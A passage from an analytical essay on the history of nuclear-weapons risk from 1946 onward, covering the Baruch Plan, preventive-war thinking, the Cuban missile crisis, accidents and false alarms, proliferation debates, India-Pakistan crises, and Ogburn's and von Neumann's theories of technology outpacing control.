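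In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice killed it. Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several reasons would have been enough to make the talks fail. The American and Soviet governments were by then negotiating largely for propaganda, and both kept working on bombs throughout. Historians have had less evidence from the Soviet side. Negotiations continued until the Soviet test of 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

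The first binding rule was a national law, the US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. It put the technology under a civilian commission and stopped the government from sharing it even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

### The temptation to strike first

After the talks failed, the United States expected to lose its nuclear lead. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg describes how that expectation shaped American strategy between 1949 and 1954.

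RAND's *Striking First* (2006) distinguishes preemptive attacks, made when an enemy seems about to strike, from preventive attacks, made much earlier because the attacker would rather fight sooner than later. People often confuse the two. A government that is losing its lead over a rival has a reason to attack preventively, because the rival would be better armed in a later war. Suppose the government would lose L₁ in a war now and L₂ in a later war, and it puts the chance of that later war at p. If it waits, its expected loss is p × L₂, so attacking now looks better whenever p is greater than L₁/L₂. In an invented example where war now would kill 2 million of its people and war later 40 million, attacking now looks better whenever p is above 5%.

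The weaker side cannot easily remove the temptation. It can promise to stay peaceful, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise once it is strong. The political scientist James Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The arithmetic also leaves out the enemy's dead and assumes that the attack would end the threat for good. Attacking replaces a possible war with a certain one, so overestimating p leads to a needless catastrophe.

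Some American officers found the reasoning convincing. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll urged the government to redefine aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, reports that when the Joint Chiefs of Staff forwarded the board's report, they bracketed the paragraphs on this proposal for the president's attention. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for Americans to be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterward General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to, and the Air Force removed him from his post.

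The military case was weaker in the late 1940s than these men made it sound. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and not many more than 100 in 1949. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might make the population more determined to fight. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe.

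The temptation to start a preventive war grew after the American nuclear monopoly ended. One estimate cited by RAND gives the United States about 1,000 bombs by the summer of 1953 and the Soviet Union around 50 in 1952. Trachtenberg finds that American officials were cautious in the winter of 1950–51, when they felt weak, and more willing to widen the Korean War once American production had pulled ahead. In September 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require starting a war "at the most propitious moment we could designate". In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs suggested that the country consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten American territory.

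Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war. In 1950 Truman approved a policy paper that ruled it out, and he wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". Eisenhower approved a similar policy in January 1955. Allies also opposed preventive war, and former war secretary Henry Stimson thought such an attack would betray what the country stood for.

RAND describes the advocates as a small minority. Trachtenberg thinks the impulse was much stronger than many scholars have realized, although two of the reviewers in a roundtable on his later work found him a little too enthusiastic on this point. The roundtable appeared on H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians. Few people outside the armed forces openly called for an attack, but the idea was not a fringe one, since two presidents had to reject it in writing. The lead created the danger that theory predicts, even though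 no attack followed.

Neither president ruled out preemption. In 1956 Eisenhower told the Joint Chiefs that in a general war he would launch the bombers as soon as he learned that Soviet troops were moving. He added that he could still call the planes back.

### Hydrogen bombs, missiles and Cuba

The Soviet test of 1949 helped persuade Truman to approve the hydrogen bomb, a weapon with no obvious upper limit on its power. The first American device, tested in November 1952, was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. An American test in the Marshall Islands in 1954 was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. The world's stockpile passed 10,000 weapons by 1959.

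The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in 1957. Unlike a bomber, a missile could not be recalled after launch. A bomber needed many hours to reach its target, but an intercontinental missile needed about half an hour, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could take less than fifteen minutes. If a government feared that its own missiles and bombers would not survive an attack, it had only a few minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

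By 1962 far more American weapons could reach the Soviet Union than Soviet weapons could reach the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to narrow that gap and partly to protect Cuba from an American invasion. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14.

President Kennedy's advisers spent days discussing an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba before they asked for a proper military estimate of how well it would work. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and one surviving missile might be enough to destroy an American city. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and kept an invasion in reserve, without knowing that the Soviet force in Cuba already had about 100 short-range nuclear warheads.

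The most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis was October 27, 1962. A Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and another strayed over Siberia. American sailors dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its exhausted captain wanted to arm the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

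Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that the Cuban missile crisis taught Kennedy that nuclear superiority was not worth pursuing. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig disagrees, arguing that states with bigger arsenals have tended to get their way in nuclear crises. The two views can be reconciled. American superiority may have helped make Khrushchev back down, but Soviet inferiority was also one of his reasons for placing missiles in Cuba. Thirteen years after the American monopoly ended, the American lead was still a source of danger because the weaker side could not yet be confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate.

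### Accidents and false alarms

No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, though some have come fairly close. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell. A safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from causing a nuclear explosion. In 1966 a bomber collided with its refueling plane over Palomares, Spain, and two of its four bombs scattered plutonium over the countryside.

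The most useful count of nuclear weapons accidents is a list of 32 that the US Department of Defense published in 1981. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a research institute in London, examines 13 cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used deliberately, either after a false warning or during a crisis.

| Decade | Accidents on the US list | Cases in the Chatham House study |
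|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 19 | Not covered |
| 1960s | 12 | 4, all in October and November 1962 |
| 1970s | 0 | 2 |
| 1980s | 1, in 1980, when the list ends | 3 |
| 1990s | Not covered | 3 |
| 2000s | Not covered | 1 |

Both counts are incomplete. The American list leaves out every Soviet accident and many lesser American ones. The journalist Eric Schlosser, in *Command and Control* (2013), cites a government laboratory's finding that at least 1,200 American weapons had been in "significant" incidents or accidents by March 1968. The Chatham House cases depend on which documents governments have released and which witnesses have talked.

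Even so, the fall in American accidents is too large to be an artifact. Declassified Pentagon stockpile figures imply about one listed accident a year for every 1,900 weapons in the 1950s and one for every 23,000 in the 1960s. Experience and better design must have helped. The accidents stopped suddenly after 1968 for a simpler reason. That January, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the Air Force ended its routine flights with nuclear-armed bombers, so the weapons were no longer regularly exposed to crashes.

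False alarms followed a different pattern. In October 1960 the rising moon triggered a false warning of a missile attack from a new radar at Thule. In November 1979 someone at the North American warning headquarters fed a training exercise into the live system, which showed a full-scale Soviet attack. A faulty computer chip caused more false missile warnings in June 1980. No good count exists for the early decades, but the warning command's figures for 1977 to 1984 total 1,152 alarms serious enough for officers to confer about a possible attack. Most were minor, and more sensitive sensors may explain part of the increase during those years.

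The Thule radar was in its first weeks of operation when it detected the moon, and the computers at the warning headquarters had been in service for about two months in November 1979. Both cases are consistent with the idea that unfamiliarity causes danger. But operators had to learn each new generation of equipment, so the problem did not fade as the weapons themselves became familiar.

### What lowered particular risks

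In 1960, members of a congressional committee visited NATO bases and found allied planes loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks keep a weapon from being armed until its crew receives a code from higher command, so a thief or a rogue officer cannot easily use it. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) notes that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, since each country was safer if the other's weapons were secure.

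Some commanders thought the locks might slow them down in a war. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this. Locks also can't prevent a mistaken launch if the people who hold the codes believe a false alarm.

During the Cuban crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy and his advisers, and Khrushchev announced his final decision over the radio to save time. To speed up communication, the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link. They chose text over voice to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. During the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, American and Soviet leaders used the hotline to explain what their fleets were doing in the Mediterranean.

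In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Disagreement over inspections had stalled negotiations since 1946, but this treaty needed none, because other states could detect an atmospheric test from a distance. Radioactive carbon in the air peaked around the time of the signing and then declined, although France and China did not sign and tested above ground for years afterward. The treaty worked as a public health measure but did little to slow the arms race, because the signatories tested underground instead.

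Missile submarines probably did the most to remove the temptation to strike first. The American submarine *George Washington* began its first patrol with nuclear missiles in November 1960, and the Soviet navy had comparable boats by the late 1960s. An attacker that cannot find the enemy's submarines cannot prevent retaliation, so it gains very little by striking first. A government with such submarines also has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because it can still retaliate after an attack.

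Neither side fully accepted this stalemate. Lieber and Press describe how the United States sent attack submarines to trail Soviet missile submarines and built increasingly accurate missiles, while the Soviet Union built a massive arsenal in the hope of gaining superiority. Neither came close to being able to disarm the other.

### Slow diffusion

Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the following decade. There are nine in 2026.

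| State | First test |
|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | August 1949 |
| Britain | October 1952 |
| France | February 1960 |
| China | October 1964 |
| India | May 1974 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 |
| North Korea | October 2006 |
| Israel | No acknowledged test; probably armed by 1967 |

Nuclear weapons spread slowly mainly because the explosive material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, is so hard to make. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and separating it took enormous factories in the 1940s. Plutonium is made in reactors and then extracted in a chemical plant. Producing these materials took about nine-tenths of the money spent on the wartime American project. Uranium ore proved too common to monopolize, but the factories were expensive and hard to hide, and few companies could supply the equipment. Inspectors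 can also measure the material and compare it with the records. Smaller enrichment machines have since weakened these barriers but not removed them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, relies on accounting for nuclear material. It recognizes as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested weapons before 1967, and they promise not to help others get the bomb. Other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate toward disarmament. The plants remain under national control, and Oppenheimer's group had concluded in 1946 that inspecting such plants would be inadequate.

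The results have been better than the group feared. Harris and colleagues stress that there have been few major violations. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

The treaty was not the only thing that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure stopped programs in South Korea and Taiwan. Trager also mentions critics who think that sharing peaceful nuclear technology has helped some states develop weapons they would otherwise not have built. But unlike an ally's protection, a treaty that lets every member check on its neighbors allows a state that could build a bomb to hold back without having to trust its rivals' word.

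### Whether the danger ended in the 1960s

The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. This view has some merit, since the superpowers never again confronted each other so directly and Khrushchev's government came out of the crisis more cautious. In 1963 it reminded the Chinese Communists that the atomic bomb "does not respect the class principle", according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*.

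The events of 1983 are the best evidence against this view. On September 26 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. The system's satellites, which had entered full service only the year before, had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Six weeks later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the exercise might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was coming. Petrov's false alarm is the stronger example, since nobody disputes that it happened.

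The damage a war could do also kept growing. The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from fewer than 40,000 in 1968 to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. By the start of 2025 it had fallen to roughly 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts after the Cold War. The treaties behind those cuts have since lapsed. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on February 5, 2026 with no successor in force. China has been expanding its arsenal quickly, and in 2022 American officials seriously feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

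Scholars disagree about why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so it is hard to say how long the luck or restraint will last. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, describes a field bitterly divided over its central questions. An essay in *American Affairs* sets out two explanations. One is that fear of retaliation has kept the peace, in which case a state that disarms on its own may make war more likely. The other, which the essay defends, is that the weapons are useless in battle, in which case cuts are safe. The first explanation better fits the behavior of Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, since both clearly feared what the other could do.

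The period from 1945 to the mid-1960s was dangerous because a government could plausibly think it would gain by striking first. Submarines largely ended that danger, but a state risk from false alarms and crises remained.

| | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| First working use | August 6, 1945 |
| First serious harm | August 6, 1945 |
| Spread beyond the first holder | August 29, 1949 |
| First binding rule | 1946 in the United States; 1963 between the main nuclear powers |
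| Lasting fall in harm | Fallout after 1963; listed American accidents after 1968; no date for the risk of war |

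## Whether new nuclear states grow more cautious, 1949 to 2026

If unfamiliarity made the early nuclear years dangerous, the danger should return each time another state gets the bomb. Indian and Pakistani leaders could read about the Cuban missile crisis, but none of them had managed one like it. Because states acquired nuclear weapons at different times, researchers can compare new owners with experienced ones.

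*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz, 2009) made the most direct comparison. It measured how long each state had possessed nuclear weapons and studied its militarized disputes, in which one government threatens, displays or uses force against another. A government reciprocates a challenge if it answers with a military threat or action of its own. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to reciprocate challenges and to have their own challenges reciprocated. The effect reversed as states possessed the weapons for longer.

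A dangerous interval would produce that pattern, but an exchange of threats is much less serious than a war. Reciprocation measures how often a challenge turns into a confrontation, not how many challenges there are or how many people die. A state could therefore get into fewer disputes after acquiring the bomb even if a larger share of them escalated.

A simpler count on Good Authority, a political science website, covers states that had the bomb by 2001 and suggests that most got into fewer disputes per year with nuclear weapons than without them. China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain all had fewer. The Soviet Union and South Africa had more, although the Soviet comparison rests on only four years without the bomb. After adjustment for economic size and worldwide trends, nuclear weapons were associated with about half a dispute less per year, a result on the edge of statistical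 significance. These averages cover all of a state's nuclear years, so they could easily hide a short early rise in disputes.

### Learning from fear

Michael Cohen, another political scientist, offers a psychological explanation for why experience might matter in his 2012 doctoral thesis, *Nuclear proliferation and the use of force*. He argues that leaders with a new bomb overestimate what they can get by threatening to use it, because they assume that such a destructive weapon must bring equally great bargaining power. If an opponent gives way after a threat, they credit the threat. They also remember their own threats more easily than the other circumstances, so they expect the next threat to work too. In Cohen's account, leaders who want to change a border or drive out a rival eventually cause a crisis in which they expect nuclear war within days or hours, and the fear makes them more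 cautious.

The psychological evidence comes from experiments in which people look at frightening images, such as snakes or the September 11 attacks, and then make choices involving risk. Frightened people take fewer risks if they believe they have some control over what frightens them; otherwise, fear has little effect. Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, expects a much stronger effect in a leader who thinks nuclear war is imminent. That is plausible, but no experiment can test it, and laboratory fear wears off within hours at most.

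Cohen's 2017 book *When Proliferation Causes Peace* begins the Soviet case in 1956, when Khrushchev hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France after they invaded Egypt. He was bluffing, and American financial pressure did far more to make them withdraw, but his son recalled him concluding that "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had a powerful effect". From 1958 Khrushchev repeatedly demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, even though the demands kept failing. Cohen finds no evidence that he feared imminent nuclear war until October 1962, when Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. That December Khrushchev said of the crisis, "It would have been insane not to have been scared." After the crisis he dropped the Berlin ultimatums and made concessions in the test ban talks.

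Khrushchev's fear is well documented, but it was not his only reason to leave Berlin alone. The Berlin Wall, built in August 1961, had already stopped the flight of East Germans that had made the city so urgent for him. He also lost power in October 1964, so there are only two years of his more cautious behavior to observe.

Pakistan had nuclear weapons by about 1990 and first tested them in May 1998. A year later, Pakistani troops posing as insurgents held mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India retook most of the posts in a war that killed more than 1,000 people. In December 2001 militants based in Pakistan attacked the Indian parliament, and the two armies faced each other at the border for ten months. After gunmen killed about 30 people at an Indian army camp in May 2002, India threatened to invade and Pakistan tested three missiles.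 According to Cohen, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, "hardly slept" at the end of May.

Secret talks about Kashmir followed. Yearly deaths in the conflict there had risen from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, but by 2012 they had fallen almost to their late-1980s level.

The evidence from Pakistan is weaker than the Soviet evidence. The Kashmir insurgency had local causes, including a 1987 state election that many Kashmiris thought was rigged, so the bomb may have had little to do with the rise in deaths. After September 11, the United States was also pressing Musharraf to restrain the militants. Cohen concedes that this pressure is difficult to separate from the effect of fear, but replies that Musharraf gave Washington no meaningful concessions and that Pakistan later released many of the militants it arrested. This reply also weakens the claim that fear transformed Pakistani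 policy.

Another difficulty is when to start counting. Cohen counts from 1959 for the Soviet Union, when it could first reliably aim nuclear missiles at the United States, but from the first test for China and the first weapons for Pakistan. The Chinese case is a 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, during which Mao Zedong feared a nuclear attack and sent other leaders out of Beijing.

| State | Possible starting dates | Crisis that frightened its leader | Years between |
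|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949, first test; 1959, missiles able to reach the United States | 1962 | 13 or 3 |
| China | 1964, first test | 1969 | 5 |
| Pakistan | About 1990, first weapons; 1998, first tests | 2002 | 12 or 4 |

The Soviet count could arguably start in 1959, since a leader cannot credibly threaten a country his weapons cannot reach. But if the dangerous interval can last anywhere from three to thirteen years, almost any crisis can be made to fit it.

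Even if Cohen is right, learning caution through crises is dangerous. Suppose each new nuclear state must go through one crisis with a 5% chance of nuclear war before it becomes cautious. Nine such states would together run a 37% chance of at least one nuclear war. Each additional state would add to that risk, however cautious it later became.

Fear can also make a leader more dangerous. Cohen (2013), in *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options?*, warned that a frightened leader who feels he has lost control might use nuclear weapons as a last resort. Cohen predicted that North Korea would cause a more serious crisis once it could hit the United States, and would then moderate its threats if Kim Jong Un was frightened but still felt he had some control. North Korea tested missiles with that range in 2017, amid mutual threats of war, and Kim met President Trump in 2018. But in 2022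 North Korea tested missiles at a record rate and passed a law allowing it to use nuclear weapons first. Events matched the prediction for about a year, although nobody outside North Korea knows whether Kim was frightened.

### Waltz and Sagan

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued that the damage the bomb could do is so obvious that even a poor or dictatorial government would behave carefully from the start, without needing a frightening lesson. Avey (2023) traces the idea back to the economist Jacob Viner, who speculated in November 1945 that the prospect of nuclear attack might make statesmen determined to avoid war. On this view, new nuclear states would face the same constraints as old ones, and there would be no dangerous interval. Waltz expected the bomb to continue spreading slowly, and concluded, in a line quoted in The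 National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, that the "gradual spread of nuclear weapons is more to be welcomed than feared".

Cohen objects that the presence of nuclear weapons alone cannot explain a change in behavior, because the weapons were there before and after the change. The Kargil war, which India and Pakistan fought a year after their nuclear tests, is also a problem for Waltz's argument. But Waltz had allowed for limited wars between nuclear states, and Kargil was far smaller than the India-Pakistan war of 1971.

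Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a jointly written book, objects that a government does not act like a single rational person. The military organizations that handle the weapons have their own routines, a preference for offensive plans and reasons to hide mistakes. A president may become more cautious while the people guarding the missiles do not. Sagan thinks nuclear weapons will eventually be used in a war between India and Pakistan.

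In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India had conducted its first nuclear test 48 years earlier, so inexperience was hardly the cause. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. The accident supports Sagan and Pakistan's restraint supports Waltz, but both can be partly right because governments may be careful to avoid starting a nuclear war and still be bad at preventing accidents.

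### Whether conflict moved elsewhere

Researchers have also tested Waltz's claim of a nuclear peace statistically, by comparing pairs of states. Earlier work suggested that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used more suitable methods and found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. The pairs also did not differ significantly in their likelihood of lower-level conflict.

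Estimates in the millions usually mean that the data contain almost no wars. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) lists only 1,115 "pair-years" between 1954 and 2010 in which both states had nuclear weapons. If ordinary pairs fought one war every 5,000 pair-years (an invented rate), a sample that small would have an 80% chance of containing no wars even if nuclear weapons made no difference. For the same reason, Bell and Miller's result does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Bell and Miller also compare states with and without the bomb, not new and experienced owners, so their result counts against Waltz's confidence more than against Horowitz's finding.

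Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, in pairs of states where only one had nuclear weapons. They think this is because states take an interest in more places after acquiring them. This is hard to reconcile with the lower dispute counts on Good Authority, but one analysis compares a nuclear state with its own past, while the other compares its relationships with those of other countries.

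Atwell and Logan (2026) argue in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that earlier studies got mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, such as fighting through allies or rebel groups. They added a measure of it and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight this way. Some of the apparent caution may therefore be a shift from direct to indirect conflict. After 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, where millions died. Leaders may have learned to protect their own countries from nuclear war without making the world more peaceful.

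This is less of a problem for Cohen's account of Kashmir, because most of the deaths there came from an insurgency that Pakistan supported, and those deaths did fall. But in November 2008, three months after Musharraf left office, gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed 166 people in Mumbai, far from Kashmir.

### India and Pakistan in 2019 and 2025

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India bombed what it called a militant camp near Balakot, in its first air strike inside Pakistan since 1971. Pakistani aircraft struck back the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. During the fighting, Indian air defenses mistakenly destroyed an Indian helicopter, killing the six men on board. Pakistan soon returned the pilot, and the crisis subsided.

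The clash of May 2025 was much larger. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, near the Kashmiri town of Pahalgam in April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. Both sides then used drones and missiles against each other on a larger scale than ever before. On May 10 India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return, and a ceasefire took effect that evening.

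India has used force against Pakistan more aggressively over time, even as it gained experience as a nuclear state. In 1999 its forces stayed on their own side of the Line of Control. Indian commandos crossed the line in 2016, Indian aircraft bombed Pakistan itself in 2019, and in 2025 India struck major air bases. Pakistan struck back in both 2019 and 2025, more than twenty years after its first nuclear tests. Horowitz's finding is about averages, so these two clashes cannot refute it, but they show that experience does not reliably make nuclear states more cautious.

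Cohen could answer that the frightened leader was Musharraf, who had left office long before 2019. But Cohen had expected successors to be cautious too, because they would probably have lived through the same fear. If the lesson is instead lost when a leader leaves office, the danger can return with each new generation of leaders, and it becomes a state risk that lasts as long as the rivalry.

India and Pakistan may also have learned the wrong lesson, since a leader who attacks a nuclear rival and gets away with it may conclude that a slightly bigger attack is safe too. After the 2019 strikes, Prime Minister Narendra Modi boasted that India had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff, and in May 2025 he said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". Together the two countries had at most 60 warheads in 2000 and about 350 in 2025. Both originally stored their weapons in pieces, which made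 hasty or unauthorized use harder, but both have since moved toward keeping some of them ready.

India and Pakistan still showed some caution in 2019 and 2025. Neither army invaded, and each round of fighting ended within days. Together, the two governments reported fewer than 100 deaths on their own sides in May 2025, compared with more than 1,000 at Kargil. Both governments seem to fear a major war but have become bolder about smaller attacks, and the danger is that they misjudge how large an attack would start a major war.

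### Too few cases

Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. They form dozens of pairs, but most provide little evidence. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict, and many of these, such as Britain and France, were allies. Their averages imply that five pairs account for about 85% of the conflict recorded among nuclear states, and that India and Pakistan alone account for more than a quarter.

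The cases also overlap, since the 2002 crisis is part of both India's and Pakistan's records, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all appear in one another's. Most of the older nuclear states gained their later experience as the Cold War was easing or after it ended, so it is hard to separate the effects of experience from those of lower international tension.

Comparison with other countries is also difficult, because a pair such as Tanzania and Turkey is a poor guide to what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith therefore compared each of three nuclear pairs with a weighted mix of other pairs. They were testing a well-known theory that nuclear weapons increase conventional conflict between rivals, and only one of the three pairs fit the prediction.

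Finally, a government is most likely to want the bomb when it is in a dangerous rivalry. If it gets the bomb when the rivalry is near its worst, conflict will probably decline afterward even if nobody learns anything. This could produce much of the pattern that Horowitz and Cohen attribute to experience.

The danger can also begin before a state has the bomb. Jung, who studied 1950 to 2000, finds that states developing nuclear weapons become likely targets of preventive attack, particularly by states that already have them. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) finds that the risk of being attacked rises as a state gets closer to the bomb and drops sharply once it has one. Israel bombed reactors in two countries without nuclear weapons, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear facilities of a third, Iran.

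## General theories of technology and control, 1922 to 2002

Ten nuclear states are too few to show whether people generally learn to live with a dangerous technology. William Ogburn, John von Neumann, David Collingridge and Carlota Perez looked for a pattern across all kinds of technology. Each explained why a new technology develops faster than people's ability to manage it, but they disagreed about whether the problem is temporary.

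### Ogburn and industrial accidents

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He separated material things, such as machines and factories, from the "adaptive culture" of laws, customs and beliefs that people use to adjust to them. He argued that in modern societies the material things usually change first, and that until the adaptive culture catches up, people live by rules made for conditions that no longer exist.

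His main test was workplace accidents. When most people worked with hand tools, accidents were few and the common law of negligence dealt with them tolerably well. An injured worker could sue an employer whose carelessness had caused the injury. But as factories and railroads spread, judges developed defenses for employers. An employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt through the fault of a fellow employee.

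State legislatures later weakened these defenses, but lawsuits remained slow and uncertain. In one New York study of 902 temporary disabilities, 44 percent of the injured workers received nothing, and another third recovered less than half of their losses. Workers' compensation laws instead provided a set payment for each kind of injury, regardless of who was at fault. No state had such a law in force before 1910, but by January 1922, 42 of the 48 states did. Ogburn dated the end of the lag to about 1915.

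The start of the lag was harder to date, because nobody had counted the early accidents. About 3.5 million men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. Ogburn applied a 1913 death rate of about one per 1,000 workers a year and estimated 3,500 deaths. Figures from 1917 suggested 30 long disabilities for every death, or about 100,000 in 1870. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws by some time between 1850 and 1870, so the lag was about half a century. At the same rates, accidents would have killed about 300,000 men between 1870 and 1910.

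Earlier laws would probably have prevented some of those deaths, since compensation makes accidents expensive for employers. Ogburn cited a group of iron and steel plants where the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, while the laws were spreading. He credited the laws with only part of the decline, because firms also wanted to keep good workers.

Ogburn attributed the delay in adopting workers' compensation to state legislatures that mostly met only every two years, people's attachment to familiar rules, and differences between groups. The workers who needed the change were only one group among many, and richer groups expected to pay for it. Ignorance does not explain the delay, since Germany had adopted workers' compensation in 1884. The regulation of steamboat boilers fits this account well, because Congress had the Franklin Institute's technical advice for sixteen years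 before it passed an effective law.

Critics have mainly attacked the idea as subjective, because measuring a lag requires someone to decide when a law should have existed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes the idea's long popularity to this weakness, which let social scientists take sides on political questions while appearing only to measure something. Ogburn partly admitted the problem when he wrote that an old arrangement appears to lag once people think of a better one. If the American lag is dated from 1884, when Germany showed that such a law was possible, it lasted about thirty years instead of fifty.

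Ogburn accepted that people might adapt before a material change, but thought this would take a great deal of planning and control. The Hague declaration of 1899 came before any workable gas weapon, but still failed. Slow legislation had little to do with that failure, so the theory of cultural lag explains accidents better than it explains war.

### Von Neumann and the size of the Earth

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he wrote *Can We Survive Technology?* for *Fortune* in June 1955. He argued that industrial machines had sped up production, transport and communication, but human reaction times and habits had hardly changed. People therefore used the extra speed mostly to do things on a larger scale rather than to save time. Companies, armies and states spread over wider areas,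 which absorbed many of the tensions that technology created. By the 1950s, this expansion was reaching the limit set by the size of the Earth.

Nuclear weapons were the clearest example of technology outgrowing the size of countries. A large country could once lose a battle, retreat and recover, but even the Soviet Union was too small to do this in a nuclear war. Von Neumann expected existing nations to become as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. He also feared that a minor invention could decide a war before the other side could develop a defense.

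He saw the bomb as one example of a wider problem. He expected that within a few decades people would be able to change the climate of whole regions for roughly what it had cost to build the railroads. The same knowledge would make climatic warfare possible, and even a well-meant project could harm people on the other side of the world. In his view, the most useful technologies could also be the most destabilizing, because both effects come from their power.

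This is why he rejected bans on particular technologies. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that a ban on one would eventually have to cover nearly all technical progress. Governments that tried to keep military science separate from open science succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also reward whoever broke it, so it would have to apply everywhere. A world authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts. Most important to him, industrial societies believed in invention too strongly to give it up, even after the world wars.

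He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that fear would be enough to do it, since the revulsion after the First World War had lasted only about twenty years. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", together with new political institutions that he did not describe.

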